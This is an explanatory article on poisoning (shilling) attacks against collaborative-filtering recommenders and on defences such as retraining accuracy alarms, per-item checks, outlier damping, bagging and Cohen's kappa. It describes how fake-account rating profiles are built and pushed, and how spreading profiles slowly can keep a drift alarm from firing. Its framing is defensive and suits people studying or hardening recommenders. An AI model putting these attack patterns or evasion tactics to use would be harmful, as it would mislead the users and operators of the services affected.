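# Defending collaborative filtering against poisoned ratings: accuracy alarms, validation sets, outlier damping and bagging

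## How false ratings change what a collaborative filter recommends

Collaborative filtering recommends films, books, products or other items to a person based on many other people's ratings. It needs no description of the items. If people who agreed with a viewer about a dozen films also liked a thirteenth, the system recommends the thirteenth to that viewer. Because the method needs ratings from many people, services that use it usually let anyone open an account, so one person can open fifty accounts and enter fifty sets of ratings. Researchers call the deliberate entry of false ratings a shilling attack, a profile injection attack or a poisoning attack.

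The usual motive is commercial. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) cites Sony Pictures, which admitted in 2001 that it had advertised new films with quotations from invented critics. Lam and Riedl belonged to the University of Minnesota group that runs MovieLens, a film recommender whose ratings many experiments in this field use. One long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were shilling new films there, but Lam and Riedl looked hard and found no evidence of it. Most published results come from attacks that researchers simulated on real ratings rather than attacks that an operator caught.

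### From ratings to recommendations

The data form a matrix with one row for each user and one column for each item. The entry r(u,i) is the rating that user u gave item i, commonly a whole number from 1 to 5. Most entries are empty. For example, the MovieLens 100K data set holds 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, which fills about 6 per cent of its matrix. The system estimates the missing entries, sorts each user's unrated items by the estimate and shows the N highest as the user's top-N list.

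User-user filtering, which dates from 1994, makes the estimate from similar people. For a user u and an item i, the system finds the k users most similar to u among those who have rated i. The similarity w(u,v) is usually a Pearson correlation: 1 when two users' ratings rise and fall together exactly, 0 when they are unrelated, −1 when they are opposed. With m(u) for a user's average rating, the prediction is

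p(u,i) = m(u) + { Σ w(u,v) · [r(v,i) − m(v)] } / Σ |w(u,v)|

where both sums run over the k neighbours v. Subtracting each neighbour's average corrects for the fact that some people mark generously and others severely.

Item-item filtering compares columns instead of rows. Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues, in *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms*, described it in 2001. To compute the similarity s(i,j) of two items, the system takes the users who rated both, subtracts each user's average from that user's ratings, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two resulting columns. The prediction is then a weighted average of the user's own ratings of the k most similar items j:

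p(u,i) = { Σ s(i,j) · r(u,j) } / Σ |s(i,j)|

Other people's ratings affect a user's recommendations only through the similarities between items. An attacker who wants to promote an item to that user therefore has to make it look similar to something the user already likes.

Matrix factorisation became prominent through the Netflix Prize, a public competition in predicting film ratings. As Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explained, the model describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers, or factors. A factor may correspond to something recognisable, such as the depth of a film's characters, or to nothing that anyone could name. If a(u) is the user's list and b(i) the item's, the prediction is their product, term by term:

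p(u,i) = a₁(u)·b₁(i) + a₂(u)·b₂(i) + …

Training chooses the numbers that minimize the total squared error, Σ c(u,i) · [r(u,i) − p(u,i)]², over the known ratings, usually with a penalty on large values. The weight c(u,i) sets how much each rating counts and is included in *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey of attacks and countermeasures by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues. With equal weights, a false rating counts as much as a genuine one, so an item with twelve genuine ratings and fifty false ones ends up with a list b(i) fitted mainly to the false ones. Every prediction for an item uses the same b(i), so false ratings that move it change the item's predicted ratings even for users who have nothing in common with the fake accounts.

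Many services now collect purchases, views or clicks instead of ratings. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) studies attacks on this implicit feedback. Each entry in the data is 1 if the user has interacted with the item and 0 if nothing is known, and the model ranks items by a predicted relevance score. An attacker therefore chooses only which items a fake account interacts with, since there are no ratings to set.

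### One added account, worked by hand

This example has five films, A to E, and four genuine users. Ana has not seen D or E, and the system must decide which to recommend to her first.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Carla | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Dov | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Fake account | 5 | 3 | 1 | – | 5 |

Suppose a user-user system with two neighbours that ignores negative correlations. On films A, B and C, Ben's ratings correlate with Ana's at 1.000, Carla's at 0.866 and Dov's at −1.000, so Dov drops out. All four genuine users have an average of 3. Without the fake account the predictions are

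D: 3 + [1.000 × (3 − 3) + 0.866 × (4 − 3)] / 1.866 = 3.46

E: 3 + [1.000 × (3 − 3) + 0.866 × (2 − 3)] / 1.866 = 2.54

and Ana sees D first. The fake account copies Ana's ratings of A, B and C, gives E the top mark and leaves D alone. Its correlation with Ana is 1.000 and its average is 3.5. For film E it takes Carla's place as the second neighbour:

E: 3 + [1.000 × (3 − 3) + 1.000 × (5 − 3.5)] / 2 = 3.75

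The prediction for D stays at 3.46, because the fake account has not rated D. Ana now sees E first.

An item-item system gives a different result on the same numbers. Before the attack, A is the only film Ana has rated that resembles D, so the prediction for D is her rating of A, 5.00. Film E resembles B (0.71) and C (0.87), which she rated 3 and 1, so its prediction is 1.90. The fake account lowers E's similarity to B to 0.11 and makes its similarity to C slightly negative. The prediction for E then depends only on her rating of B and rises to 3.00, which is still well below the prediction for D.

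A false rating changes the prediction more when the system uses only one neighbour. *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, by Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, describes a bookshop with seven genuine readers. The reader most similar to a customer named Alice has a correlation of 0.94 with her and rated a certain book 2, so the system predicts that Alice would rate it 2. When a fake reader with a correlation of 1.00 rates the book 5, the prediction becomes 5.

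### What an attack profile contains

Both examples make the attack easier than it would be in practice. An attacker would seldom know a particular customer's ratings and would want to reach thousands of customers, so real attack profiles have to resemble many people at once, based on limited information.

An attack profile is the set of ratings that one fake account enters. The attack size is the number of such accounts, often given as a percentage of the genuine users. In a push attack, the attacker gives a target item the highest rating so that it appears in more recommendation lists. In a nuke attack, the attacker gives the target the lowest rating to keep it out of lists. The profile also rates filler items to make the account look similar to real users. Some attack patterns add selected items, which the attacker picks for a particular association. The 2005 paper *Effective Attack Models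 for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, by Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, described the patterns that later work still uses as a baseline.

| Pattern | Selected items | Filler ratings | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Scattered around the average of all ratings | One overall average |
| Average | None | Scattered around each item's own average | The average of every filler item |
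| Bandwagon | A few best-sellers, at the top mark | As in the random pattern | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Items that a chosen group likes, at the top mark | The lowest mark | What that group likes |

Lam and Riedl tested how much it helps an attacker to know each item's average rating, which the average pattern uses. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake accounts to nearly a million MovieLens ratings by 7,463 users and targeted 22 films, from unreleased titles to long-standing favourites. In a user-user system, 100 random profiles raised the targets' predicted ratings by 0.83 points on average, and 100 average profiles raised them by 1.30. Many sites print item averages beside the item, so attackers can often look them up. The bandwagon pattern does not need item averages, yet Mobasher and colleagues found it about as effective as the average pattern against user-user filtering, because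 nearly everyone has rated some of the best-sellers.

Item-item filtering held up much better in Lam and Riedl's test, with shifts of 0.07 and 0.47 for the same two attacks, and they advised operators to prefer it. But it is still vulnerable to the segment pattern, which Mobasher's group designed to make a target resemble films that one audience already likes. Williams and colleagues tested this pattern on people who had given 4 or 5 to at least three of five well-known horror films. An attack size of 1 per cent, about ten accounts, raised the item-item prediction for those people by about 0.6 points. The average over all users was unremarkable, so an operator who looked only at that average would have underestimated the attack.

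Rating more fillers can give a fake account more influence, but it also makes the account easier to detect. Practical user-user systems reduce a correlation based on few common items. Lam and Riedl's version scaled it by n/50 for n common films, so a fake account that shares five films with a user keeps a tenth of its weight. Their fake accounts therefore rated every film in the system, and they acknowledged that an operator could easily catch such accounts by looking for implausibly many ratings. Mobasher and colleagues reported that the average pattern works just as well against user-user filtering with a small subset of fillers, so a defender cannot rely on attack profiles being large.

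New and obscure items are the easiest to push. In Lam and Riedl's user-user experiments, the number of ratings a film already had accounted for most of the variation in how much an attack of 100 average profiles increased its recommendations (r² = 0.87). The spread of those ratings had no such relation.

Since about 2016 researchers have also computed attack profiles instead of writing them by rule. In such an optimised attack the fake ratings F are the solution of a two-level problem, which Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, state in roughly this form:

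choose F to maximise Attack(θ), where θ = the parameters that minimise Loss(genuine data + F)

The attacker trains a model on the genuine and false data together, measures how well the target does, adjusts the false data and trains again. This matters to defenders mainly because the false ratings need not follow any pattern in the table above. Few attackers can train on the operator's own model, so they usually build a substitute and hope that the result carries over. Many of these attacks also need data that an outsider would struggle to get. *Spattack* (2025) reports that several assume access to the complete history of every user's interactions. The newest attacks also disturb other recommendations less than earlier methods did. One example is the attack in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Vo and Nguyen, 2026), which uses a coordinating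 program to direct a group of software agents.

### Measuring accuracy and measuring the attack

Push and nuke attacks target particular items. An untargeted attack is meant to make recommendations worse in general, for instance so that customers leave for a competitor. Which measurements are useful depends on the type of attack.

Accuracy measures compare a system's output with a held-out set, that is, ratings kept out of training. For n held-out ratings, the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error are

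MAE = Σ |r(u,i) − p(u,i)| / n

RMSE = √{ Σ [r(u,i) − p(u,i)]² / n }

Because RMSE squares errors, it is more sensitive to a few large ones. When the recommended list matters more than the predicted rating, or when the data are clicks, researchers use precision and recall at N. Precision at N is the share of the N recommended items that the user liked in the held-out set. Recall at N is the share of the user's held-out liked items that appear in the list. If a list of ten contains two of a user's eight held-out liked items, precision is 0.20 and recall is 0.25.

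An attack's success is measured by its effect on the target item. Prediction shift is the predicted rating after the attack minus the predicted rating before it, averaged over users and targets. A push attack aims for a positive shift and a nuke attack for a negative one. In the worked example, Ana's shift for film E is +1.21 in the user-user system and +1.10 in the item-item system, but only the user-user system changes what she sees first. Because prediction shift doesn't capture that difference, a second measure is necessary. The hit ratio is the share of users whose top-N list contains the target. For Ana, with N = 1, it goes from 0 to 1 under user-user filtering and stays at 0 under item-item filtering.

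Lam and Riedl used a measure similar to the hit ratio, called expected top-N occupancy, which is the average number of target items in a user's list, with ties broken at random. If one target holds second place in a top-5 list, and another is among three items tied for the last two places, the occupancy is 1 + 2/3, or about 1.67. They set N to 40 because the median MovieLens search ended within the first 40 films. Against user-user filtering, 100 average profiles raised occupancy from 0.57 to about 11.5 of the 22 target films.

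In their item-item results, the attack that shifted predictions more raised occupancy less. Pushing with 100 random profiles shifted predictions by only 0.07 points but more than tripled occupancy, from 0.24 to about 0.8. The same number of average profiles shifted predictions nearly seven times as far, but occupancy rose only to about 0.5. A small shift can be enough to put an item on a list, and a large one can still leave it well below the cutoff. For a service that shows lists, hit ratio or occupancy is the better guide to harm, so reporting only a defence's reduction in prediction shift leaves out the more important number.

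Measures of overall accuracy can miss an attack on a single item. Suppose a target film accounts for 100 of 100,000 held-out ratings and an attack shifts every prediction for it by 1.4 points. The film's own contribution to MAE can then grow by at most 0.0014. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, a 2005 workshop paper, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues used "robustness" for the performance of the whole system before and after an attack and "stability" for what happens to the attacked item. Later usage is looser. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Recommender System*, call a recommender robust if a bounded change to its training data alters its results on the test data by no more than a set threshold. If "results" means average accuracy, a system can satisfy that definition even when an attack pushes one product into thousands of recommendation lists. Average accuracy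 directly measures success only for untargeted attacks, which aim to lower it.

### Where a defence can act

The earliest defence comes before training, when the operator can compare accounts or incoming ratings with data from a trusted source and leave out whatever looks false. If this works, it protects every kind of model that later uses the data. But genuine behaviour varies, and Nguyen and colleagues observe that a filter easily mistakes real users for fake ones because tastes shift with seasons and fashions. They also observe that fake accounts are a tiny minority. If 100 of 10,000 accounts are fake, a filter that catches all 100 but also flags 2 per cent of the genuine users will flag 298 accounts, and about two-thirds of those will belong to real customers.

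During training, the operator can keep every account but limit its influence. In matrix factorisation, one simple way is to reduce the weight c(u,i) of suspicious ratings in the error that training minimises. Zhang and colleagues group this damping with removal as two responses to a suspected fraudster. If the suspect is actually a genuine user with unusual taste, damping takes away only some of their influence, while removal takes away all of it. Zhang and colleagues also list adversarial training, which adds small deliberate disturbances during training so that later ones affect the model less.

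The operator can also train several models, each on a different random sample of the users, and let them vote on what to recommend. A fake account can influence only the models whose samples include it, and if those are few enough, their votes cannot change the result. Nobody has to identify the fake account for this to work. However, each model learns from less data, which can reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. Wang and colleagues count cooperation between models as a form of robust training, but the voting happens after training and can be added to almost any recommender.

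After deployment, the operator can track accuracy, the agreement between successive versions of the model, or the flow of ratings to each item, and investigate when any of these changes. Burke and colleagues pointed out that if suspicious behaviour by particular accounts revealed the attack, the operator can easily delete those accounts. But if the only evidence is that the system as a whole has drifted, the operator may be unable to tell false profiles from genuine ones and can only try to compensate for the bias.

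Delay in removing fake ratings also does harm. Lam and Riedl cite an earlier experiment in which users who saw a manipulated prediction tended to rate the film closer to it. A push attack that runs for weeks may therefore lead real customers to give inflated ratings, which remain in the matrix after the operator deletes every fake account.

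## Retraining on a schedule and raising an alarm when accuracy falls

A service has to retrain its recommender regularly because new users, items and ratings keep arriving. After each retraining, the operator can compare the new model with the previous one before any customer sees its recommendations. If the new model is clearly less accurate, the latest ratings may include false ones. This check adds little work if the operator already measures accuracy, and nobody has to decide which accounts look suspicious.

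### The procedure

1. Keep the previous model and a dated copy of its training data, then train a new model on all ratings to date.
2. Compute the new model's MAE on a held-out set. Another number can take its place, such as precision at N or Cohen's kappa between successive models.
3. Calculate the mean M and the standard deviation S of the scores from, say, the last 20 retrainings.
4. Raise an alarm if the new MAE exceeds M + k·S, where k is a number that the operator chooses, often 2 or 3.
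5. After an alarm, go on serving the previous model, set aside the ratings that arrived since its training, and investigate.

For example, if M = 0.730 and S = 0.004, k = 3 puts the threshold at 0.742. A lower k catches smaller attacks but causes more false alarms. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the operator retrains daily, k = 2 gives about eight false alarms a year and k = 3 about one every two years. These rates assume a reliable S, and if the operator estimates S from only ten retrainings, k = 3 gives three or four a year. The held-out set also has to be free of fake ratings, since a model trained on fake ratings may predict other fake ratings well.

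Setting the new ratings aside matters as much as restoring the old model, because any false ratings left in the matrix will do the same damage at the next retraining. To find the cause, the operator can retrain repeatedly, leaving out a different batch of new ratings each time, and see when accuracy recovers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a related technique called poison forensics, which traces a detected attack back to the responsible training examples.

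### What Lam and Riedl measured

In 2004 Lam and Riedl tested their hypothesis that an operator could not detect shilling with the usual accuracy measures. They ran 24 attacks on the MovieLens data described earlier (999,799 ratings of 3,404 films), one for each combination of push or nuke, random or average profiles, three attack sizes, and user-user or item-item filtering. Before and after each attack, they measured MAE by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the ratings into five parts, tests a model on each part after training it on the other four, and averages the results.

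The attacks with 100 accounts had these effects:

| Method | Attack | Profiles | Rise in MAE | Change in targets' top-40 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-user | Push | Random | 0.009 | +1,649% |
| User-user | Push | Average | 0.019 | +1,918% |
| User-user | Nuke | Random | 0.010 | −32% |
| User-user | Nuke | Average | 0.023 | −75% |
| Item-item | Push | Random | 0.004 | +229% |
| Item-item | Push | Average | 0.010 | +117% |
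| Item-item | Nuke | Random | 0.004 | +333% |
| Item-item | Nuke | Average | 0.014 | −71% |

No attack raised MAE by more than 0.023, and smaller attacks were even harder to notice. Adding 25 random profiles increased the targets' appearances by 711 per cent but raised MAE by only 0.002.

The rise in MAE was also a poor guide to how much harm an attack did. Against user-user filtering, 100 random profiles raised MAE by almost the same amount whether they pushed or nuked the targets, but the push attack multiplied the targets' appearances more than seventeenfold, while the nuke attack cut them by only a third. Against item-item filtering, random nuke profiles even made the targets appear more often.

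Lam and Riedl concluded that they had too little evidence to support or reject their hypothesis. The changes in MAE looked tiny. An earlier experiment had shown that users notice when predictions are off by a full point, but that is over 40 times larger than these changes, and MovieLens displayed predictions only in half-point steps. However, researchers often treat differences as small as these between two algorithms as significant, so an operator who follows MAE closely might notice some attacks. Lam and Riedl advised watching for sharp changes in such measures "but worry anyway", because many effective attacks would not show up in them.

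Their attacks were also unusually heavy. Every fake account rated every film, so 100 accounts added about 340,000 ratings, a third as many as all the genuine users had entered. Fake accounts that rated fewer films would probably change MAE less. The genuine ratings stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't measure how much MAE varies between ordinary retrainings. A rise of 0.019 is an obvious alarm if S is 0.002, but unremarkable if S is 0.02.

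### Why the average moves so little

If the target items make up a share f of the held-out ratings, and an attack shifts their predictions by at most s points, errors on the targets can raise MAE by at most f·s. The earlier example of a single film among 100,000 held-out ratings is one case of this bound.

Lam and Riedl's 22 targets together have 10,010 ratings, about 1 per cent of the data. The push attack with 100 average profiles had a prediction shift of 1.3 points. If it had added 1.3 points of error to the prediction for each of those ratings, the overall MAE would have risen by 0.010 × 1.3 = 0.013. This is only an illustration, because prediction shift is an average over users and films that doesn't weight films by their number of ratings, and raising a prediction that was too low makes it more accurate.

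Some of the measured 0.019 rise in MAE must have come from films the attack did not target. The targets' ratings average about 3.65, so even if the attack had moved every prediction for them to the maximum of 5, their average error would have been about 1.35 points and their contribution to MAE less than 0.014. The fake accounts presumably also displaced better neighbours in predictions for the other films. An attacker gains nothing from this side effect, so a more careful attacker could promote the targets just as much with a smaller rise in MAE.

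The dilution is much worse for obscure films. Four popular films account for 81 per cent of the targets' ratings, while the eleven least-rated targets have 314 ratings in total. If the prediction for each of those 314 were off by 4 points, the largest error possible on this scale, MAE would rise by 0.0013. One target had no ratings, so errors in its predictions could not affect MAE. Films with few ratings are also the easiest to push, so the alarm is weakest against the attacks most likely to succeed.

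### How much accuracy changes without an attack

Some of the variation in measured accuracy comes from the choice of held-out ratings. For *The Effect of Random Seeds for Data Splitting on Recommendation Accuracy* (2023), Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues split each of nine data sets at random 20 times, with 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. They measured the accuracy of the first 1, 5 and 10 recommendations. For item-item filtering with a single recommendation, the best split on one data set scored 6.3 per cent above the average and 12.2 per cent above the worst. Five-fold cross-validation cut the largest deviation to 2.3 per cent but required training five models. The variation was smaller for longer lists. An operator can avoid much of this noise by scoring the new and previous models on the same held-out ratings.

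The fall in accuracy needed to trigger an alarm also depends on the type of model. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, a 2024 paper, compares methods on ten random splits of MovieLens 100K. Soft-Impute and RDMC fill in the missing ratings by assuming that a few underlying patterns explain the matrix. Both had an average MAE of about 0.73, which varied little between splits. For neural matrix factorisation, which replaces the simple product of factors with a neural network, the range was about ten times as wide, so an alarm with the same k would go off only after a far larger fall in accuracy. But a model with a steady MAE can still be vulnerable to attack. When fake accounts gave a popular film the lowest rating, Soft-Impute's predictions for that film fell enough that the system might recommend it to far fewer users. The predictions of RDMC, which limits the influence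 of large errors, barely changed.

Genuine ratings also change over time, which Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, attribute to user behaviour, the service's interface and outside events. They trained three algorithms on one year of five-star book reviews from Goodreads, then retrained them with a second year added. To simulate a sudden change, they relabelled half the books in the second year so that the algorithms treated them as new. They measured accuracy as the share of users whose held-out book appeared in a top-20 list. On the first year's held-out books, retraining raised that share by 0.038 for user-user filtering and by 0.008 for neural matrix factorisation, but lowered it by 0.011 for a matrix factorisation model trained to rank items. A fixed alarm threshold could therefore work for one algorithm but not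 for another.

The same experiment gives an idea of how much an unnecessary rollback hurts performance. On the second year's held-out books, the models that Lavoura and colleagues trained only on the first year scored between 0.18 and 0.28 lower than the retrained ones. A day-old model would lose far less than a year-old one that lacks half the current catalogue. Still, an operator who rolls back after every false alarm will handle new items badly.

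Software changes can also trigger alarms. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate recommenders, cites evidence that three common software packages give significantly different results for the same algorithm, even with matching settings. To test for this, an operator can run the new software on the previous ratings. If accuracy falls there too, the new ratings did not cause the drop. No similar test can distinguish an attack from a real change in taste. Isaac and Reno (2023), in *AI Product Security*, a guide for developers, write that a similar check for shifts in the training data may not distinguish natural drift from poisoning but can still prompt an investigation.

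An attacker can exploit the allowance for drift by adding profiles slowly. Suppose S is 0.004 and an attacker spreads 100 average profiles evenly over 20 retrainings, raising MAE by 0.019 in total. The newest score is then only about 0.010 above the mean of the previous 20. The steady rise has also increased S to about 0.007, so with k = 3 the threshold is 0.020 above the mean and the alarm probably doesn't go off. The operator could also compare each new model with one from several months earlier, but more natural drift would accumulate over that time.

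### Targeted attacks and overall accuracy

Monitoring average accuracy works best against untargeted attacks. NIST, writing about classifiers, says that standard performance measures usually reveal attacks meant to degrade a whole model, because those attacks cause a large drop. It adds that preventing such attacks during training is better than detecting them afterward. An untargeted attacker who keeps each drop small enough to avoid an alarm also limits the damage. A push attack, however, can succeed completely without changing overall accuracy.

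In *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (2019), Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that updated itself continuously. False training examples made up 10 per cent of its data and were designed only to make it confuse 6 and 9. The error rate between those two digits rose from 12 to 25 per cent, but the effect on overall error was smaller because the other eight digits were unaffected. The researchers therefore recommend checking each digit separately.

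In a second experiment, Collinge and colleagues used an untargeted attack and a defense that responded automatically to measured accuracy. They combined a classifier that adapts quickly with one that adapts slowly, and adjusted the weight of each according to its performance on 200 clean examples. The fast classifier's weight was 0.92 before the attack and gradually fell to 0.08 during it, so the slow classifier largely determined the output. This is similar to a rollback, but it is gradual and reverses by itself when the fast classifier recovers. The defense works only if the attack lowers accuracy on the clean examples. According to *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), targeted attacks on classifiers have little effect on overall performance.

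Recent tests on recommenders show the same pattern. *VENOMREC* (2026) reports accuracy with and without attacks on a recommender that uses a language model and draws on product text, pictures and purchases. The attacks affected 0.1 per cent of users. The strongest attack required more than false ratings because it also altered the target product's text and picture. The table compares it with a simple attack in which fake accounts interact with random products. Accuracy is the hit ratio, which measures how often genuine users' held-out products appear in their top-20 lists. Reach is the share of test users whose list contains the target.

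| Amazon data set | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, random accounts | Reach, random accounts | Accuracy, strongest attack | Reach, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.342 | 0.336 | 13% | 0.338 | 72% |
| Sports | 0.377 | 0.352 | 12% | 0.357 | 58% |
| Toys | 0.346 | 0.320 | 6% | 0.320 | 87% |

The random accounts reduced accuracy by about as much as the strongest attack, yet they put the target in far fewer lists. The strongest attack lowered accuracy by only 1.3 per cent on the clothing data, but by 7.7 per cent on the toys data. *VENOMREC* describes the accuracy as comparable to the clean model's, but an operator with a well-calibrated alarm might well notice the larger fall. The alarm would not show whether the target had reached 6 per cent of users or 87 per cent. Promotion reduces accuracy so little because a single pushed product takes only one of the 20 places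 in a list and displaces the product ranked last.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires*, found a similar pattern in recommenders that learn only from links between users and items. In their tests, fake accounts numbered at most 1 per cent of genuine users. On data from the review site Epinions, replacing a random attack with an optimised one changed one model's recall at 50 only from 0.2403 to 0.2400, but raised the hit ratio for the target items from 1.1 to 2.5 per cent. These figures don't include a clean model for comparison, but they show that the success of a push attack can more than double with almost no change in overall recall.

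### Checking each item and its place in the lists

Researchers now use rating errors such as MAE less often. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of papers that repeat earlier experiments, finds that most of these papers measure the accuracy of top-N lists and few measure robustness. But list accuracy, like MAE, is an average over all users and items. A check like Collinge's, which looks at each digit separately, would look at each item separately.

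One version of the alarm tracks the average of p(u,i) − r(u,i) over an item's held-out ratings, which moves by the same amount as the predictions. This works for popular items. The most-rated film among Lam and Riedl's targets had 2,654 ratings, so a held-out fifth would contain about 530. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.9, a shift of 0.12 points would be three standard errors and would stand out. A film with 48 ratings would have about ten held out, and the shift would have to reach about 0.85 points to stand out as clearly. A film with seven ratings would have only one or two held out, too few for the check to be useful.

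An operator can count how many users' top-N lists contain each item without any held-out ratings, so this check also covers new releases. In Lam and Riedl's push attack with 100 average profiles, the average target went from about 190 users' top-40 lists to about 3,900. *PACT* (2026), a study of attacks on news recommendation, similarly reports the average number of target articles in a user's list alongside overall accuracy. Unlike the researchers, an operator does not know which items were attacked, as Lam and Riedl pointed out, and so has to check every item.

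Checking thousands of items produces many more false alarms. With 3,404 films and k = 3, between four and five films would on average exceed the threshold by chance at each retraining, even if the counts followed a normal distribution. Reducing that to one false alarm in 100 retrainings would require a k of about 4.5. Real counts are less regular, since a film can become popular overnight after winning a prize. Recommendation lists are also unstable. *FINEST* (Oh, 2024) reports that small changes in the training data can considerably alter a modern recommender's output. Having a person review a flagged item, and perhaps the accounts that recently rated it, is therefore safer than automatically rolling back the whole model.

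Another option is to compare items with one another inside a single model. SIM, a defence proposed by Wang, Gao and colleagues, approximates the items' factors with a few shared patterns and measures how badly each item fits. It flags items whose misfit is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the average. Because the comparison needs no earlier scores, a slow attack cannot shift its baseline the way it shifts a running mean. During training, SIM then reduces the similarity between flagged items and their closest users. Against the optimised attack, it cut the target items' hit ratio from 0.36 per cent to zero on film ratings from the Chinese site Douban, but only from 1.64 to 1.44 per cent on the much sparser Epinions data. Protection began to weaken at thresholds above three standard deviations on Douban but above one on Epinions, where a very low threshold flagged too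 many genuine items and reduced accuracy.

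## Cohen's kappa as a warning signal

The retraining alarm could use Cohen's kappa instead of MAE. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same cases into categories. Unlike plain accuracy, it subtracts the agreement expected by chance. An operator could use it to compare a recommender's predictions with users' actual ratings, one version of the recommender with the next, or one detector of fake accounts with another.

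### The formula and its weighted form

Kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement p_o is the share of cases that have the same label in both sets. The expected agreement p_e is the share that would match by chance if the two sets were unrelated but each kept its own mix of labels. For two labels, such as like and dislike, *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), which uses kappa to compare judgments of an audio model's answers, gives p_e in this form:

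p_e = L₁·L₂ + D₁·D₂

Here L₁ and D₁ are the shares of likes and dislikes in the first set, and L₂ and D₂ are the shares in the second. The denominator 1 − p_e is the largest possible improvement on chance. Kappa is therefore 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose 90 per cent of held-out ratings are likes. A model that predicts "like" every time has an accuracy of 0.90 but a kappa of 0, because p_e, the agreement expected by chance, is also 0.90. Correcting for chance also helps when data sets have different numbers of labels, which is why *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024), a study of language-model benchmarks, used kappa to score predictions against true answers.

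For star ratings, p_e is the sum of five products, one for each star value, as *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) sets out for scores from 1 to 5. But this plain version penalises a prediction of 3 for a two-star film as heavily as a prediction of 5. The weighted version penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

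κ_w = 1 − { Σ (i − j)² · o(i,j) } / { Σ (i − j)² · e(i,j) }

Both sums run over all 25 pairs of star values. Here o(i,j) is the share of cases with i stars in the first set and j in the second. The share expected by chance, e(i,j), is the share of i-star ratings in the first set times the share of j-star ratings in the second. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026), a study of search results, uses these quadratic weights for relevance grades from 0 to 3 and plain kappa for two labels. *An Artificial Intelligence approach to Shadow Rating* (2019) applies the weights to nine rating classes.

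The weights make a large difference when an attack moves predictions a long way. Suppose there are 100 held-out ratings, 20 at each star value, and a model predicts all but ten of the two-star ratings correctly. Plain kappa is 0.875 whether the model predicts 3 or 5 for those ten, while weighted kappa is 0.97 if it predicts 3 and 0.79 if it predicts 5. Both versions require the operator to round predictions to whole stars, which discards some information. For example, an attack that raises a prediction from 3.55 to 4.45 may change MAE but not kappa, because both values round to 4.

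### The precedent in medical classifiers

The precedent for monitoring several accuracy measures comes from medicine. *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues, 2015) presents a general method for generating false training data and tests it on six learning algorithms and five healthcare data sets. The attack could steer a classifier towards a chosen diagnosis or just cause errors. It worked on data sets that grow over time and, less effectively, when the attacker could not see the training data.

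As a countermeasure, Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues proposed tracking "various accuracy metrics" and looking for deviations. They benchmarked this defence, according to their abstract, which does not mention kappa or give alarm thresholds or detection rates. The proposal is a precedent for monitoring accuracy in general, but not evidence for kappa.

The evidence also concerns classifiers rather than recommenders. A medical classifier sorts every patient into the same few categories, so a test set can contain many examples of each. A recommender makes separate predictions for thousands of items, many of which have few or no held-out ratings.

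Such alarms also need a clean baseline, a weakness that later work on classifiers addresses. Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023) use measures of the suspect data set's complexity to estimate the accuracy a classifier would have had on clean data, then compare that estimate with the accuracy on the suspect data. This would help an operator who has no trustworthy earlier model.

No published study appears to have tested kappa as a poisoning alarm in a recommender, so any estimate of how well it might work has to come from calculations and from evidence about related measures.

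### A push attack in a sample of 1,000 ratings

Suppose an operator has 1,000 held-out ratings, reduced to likes and dislikes, and the model's predictions compare with them as follows.

| | Predicted like | Predicted dislike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual like | 560 | 90 | 650 |
| Actual dislike | 110 | 240 | 350 |
| Total | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 0.80. The expected agreement is 0.65 × 0.67 + 0.35 × 0.33 = 0.551, so

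κ = (0.800 − 0.551) / (1 − 0.551) = 0.555

A push attack now makes the model predict "like" for seven of the 240 dislikes it had predicted correctly. Accuracy falls to 0.793, p_e rises to 0.553 and kappa falls to 0.537.

That drop of 0.018 is too small to notice if the operator draws a new random sample after each retraining. The standard error of kappa, which measures how much it varies from one sample to another, is approximately

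√{ p_o · (1 − p_o) / n } / (1 − p_e) = 0.0126 / 0.449 = 0.028

An alarm set at three standard errors would go off only if kappa fell by about 0.085. The attack would have to spoil 33 of the 240 correct dislikes to cause a drop that large. Detecting the original attack at three standard errors would take a sample of about 23,000 ratings, if the attack affected the same share of them.

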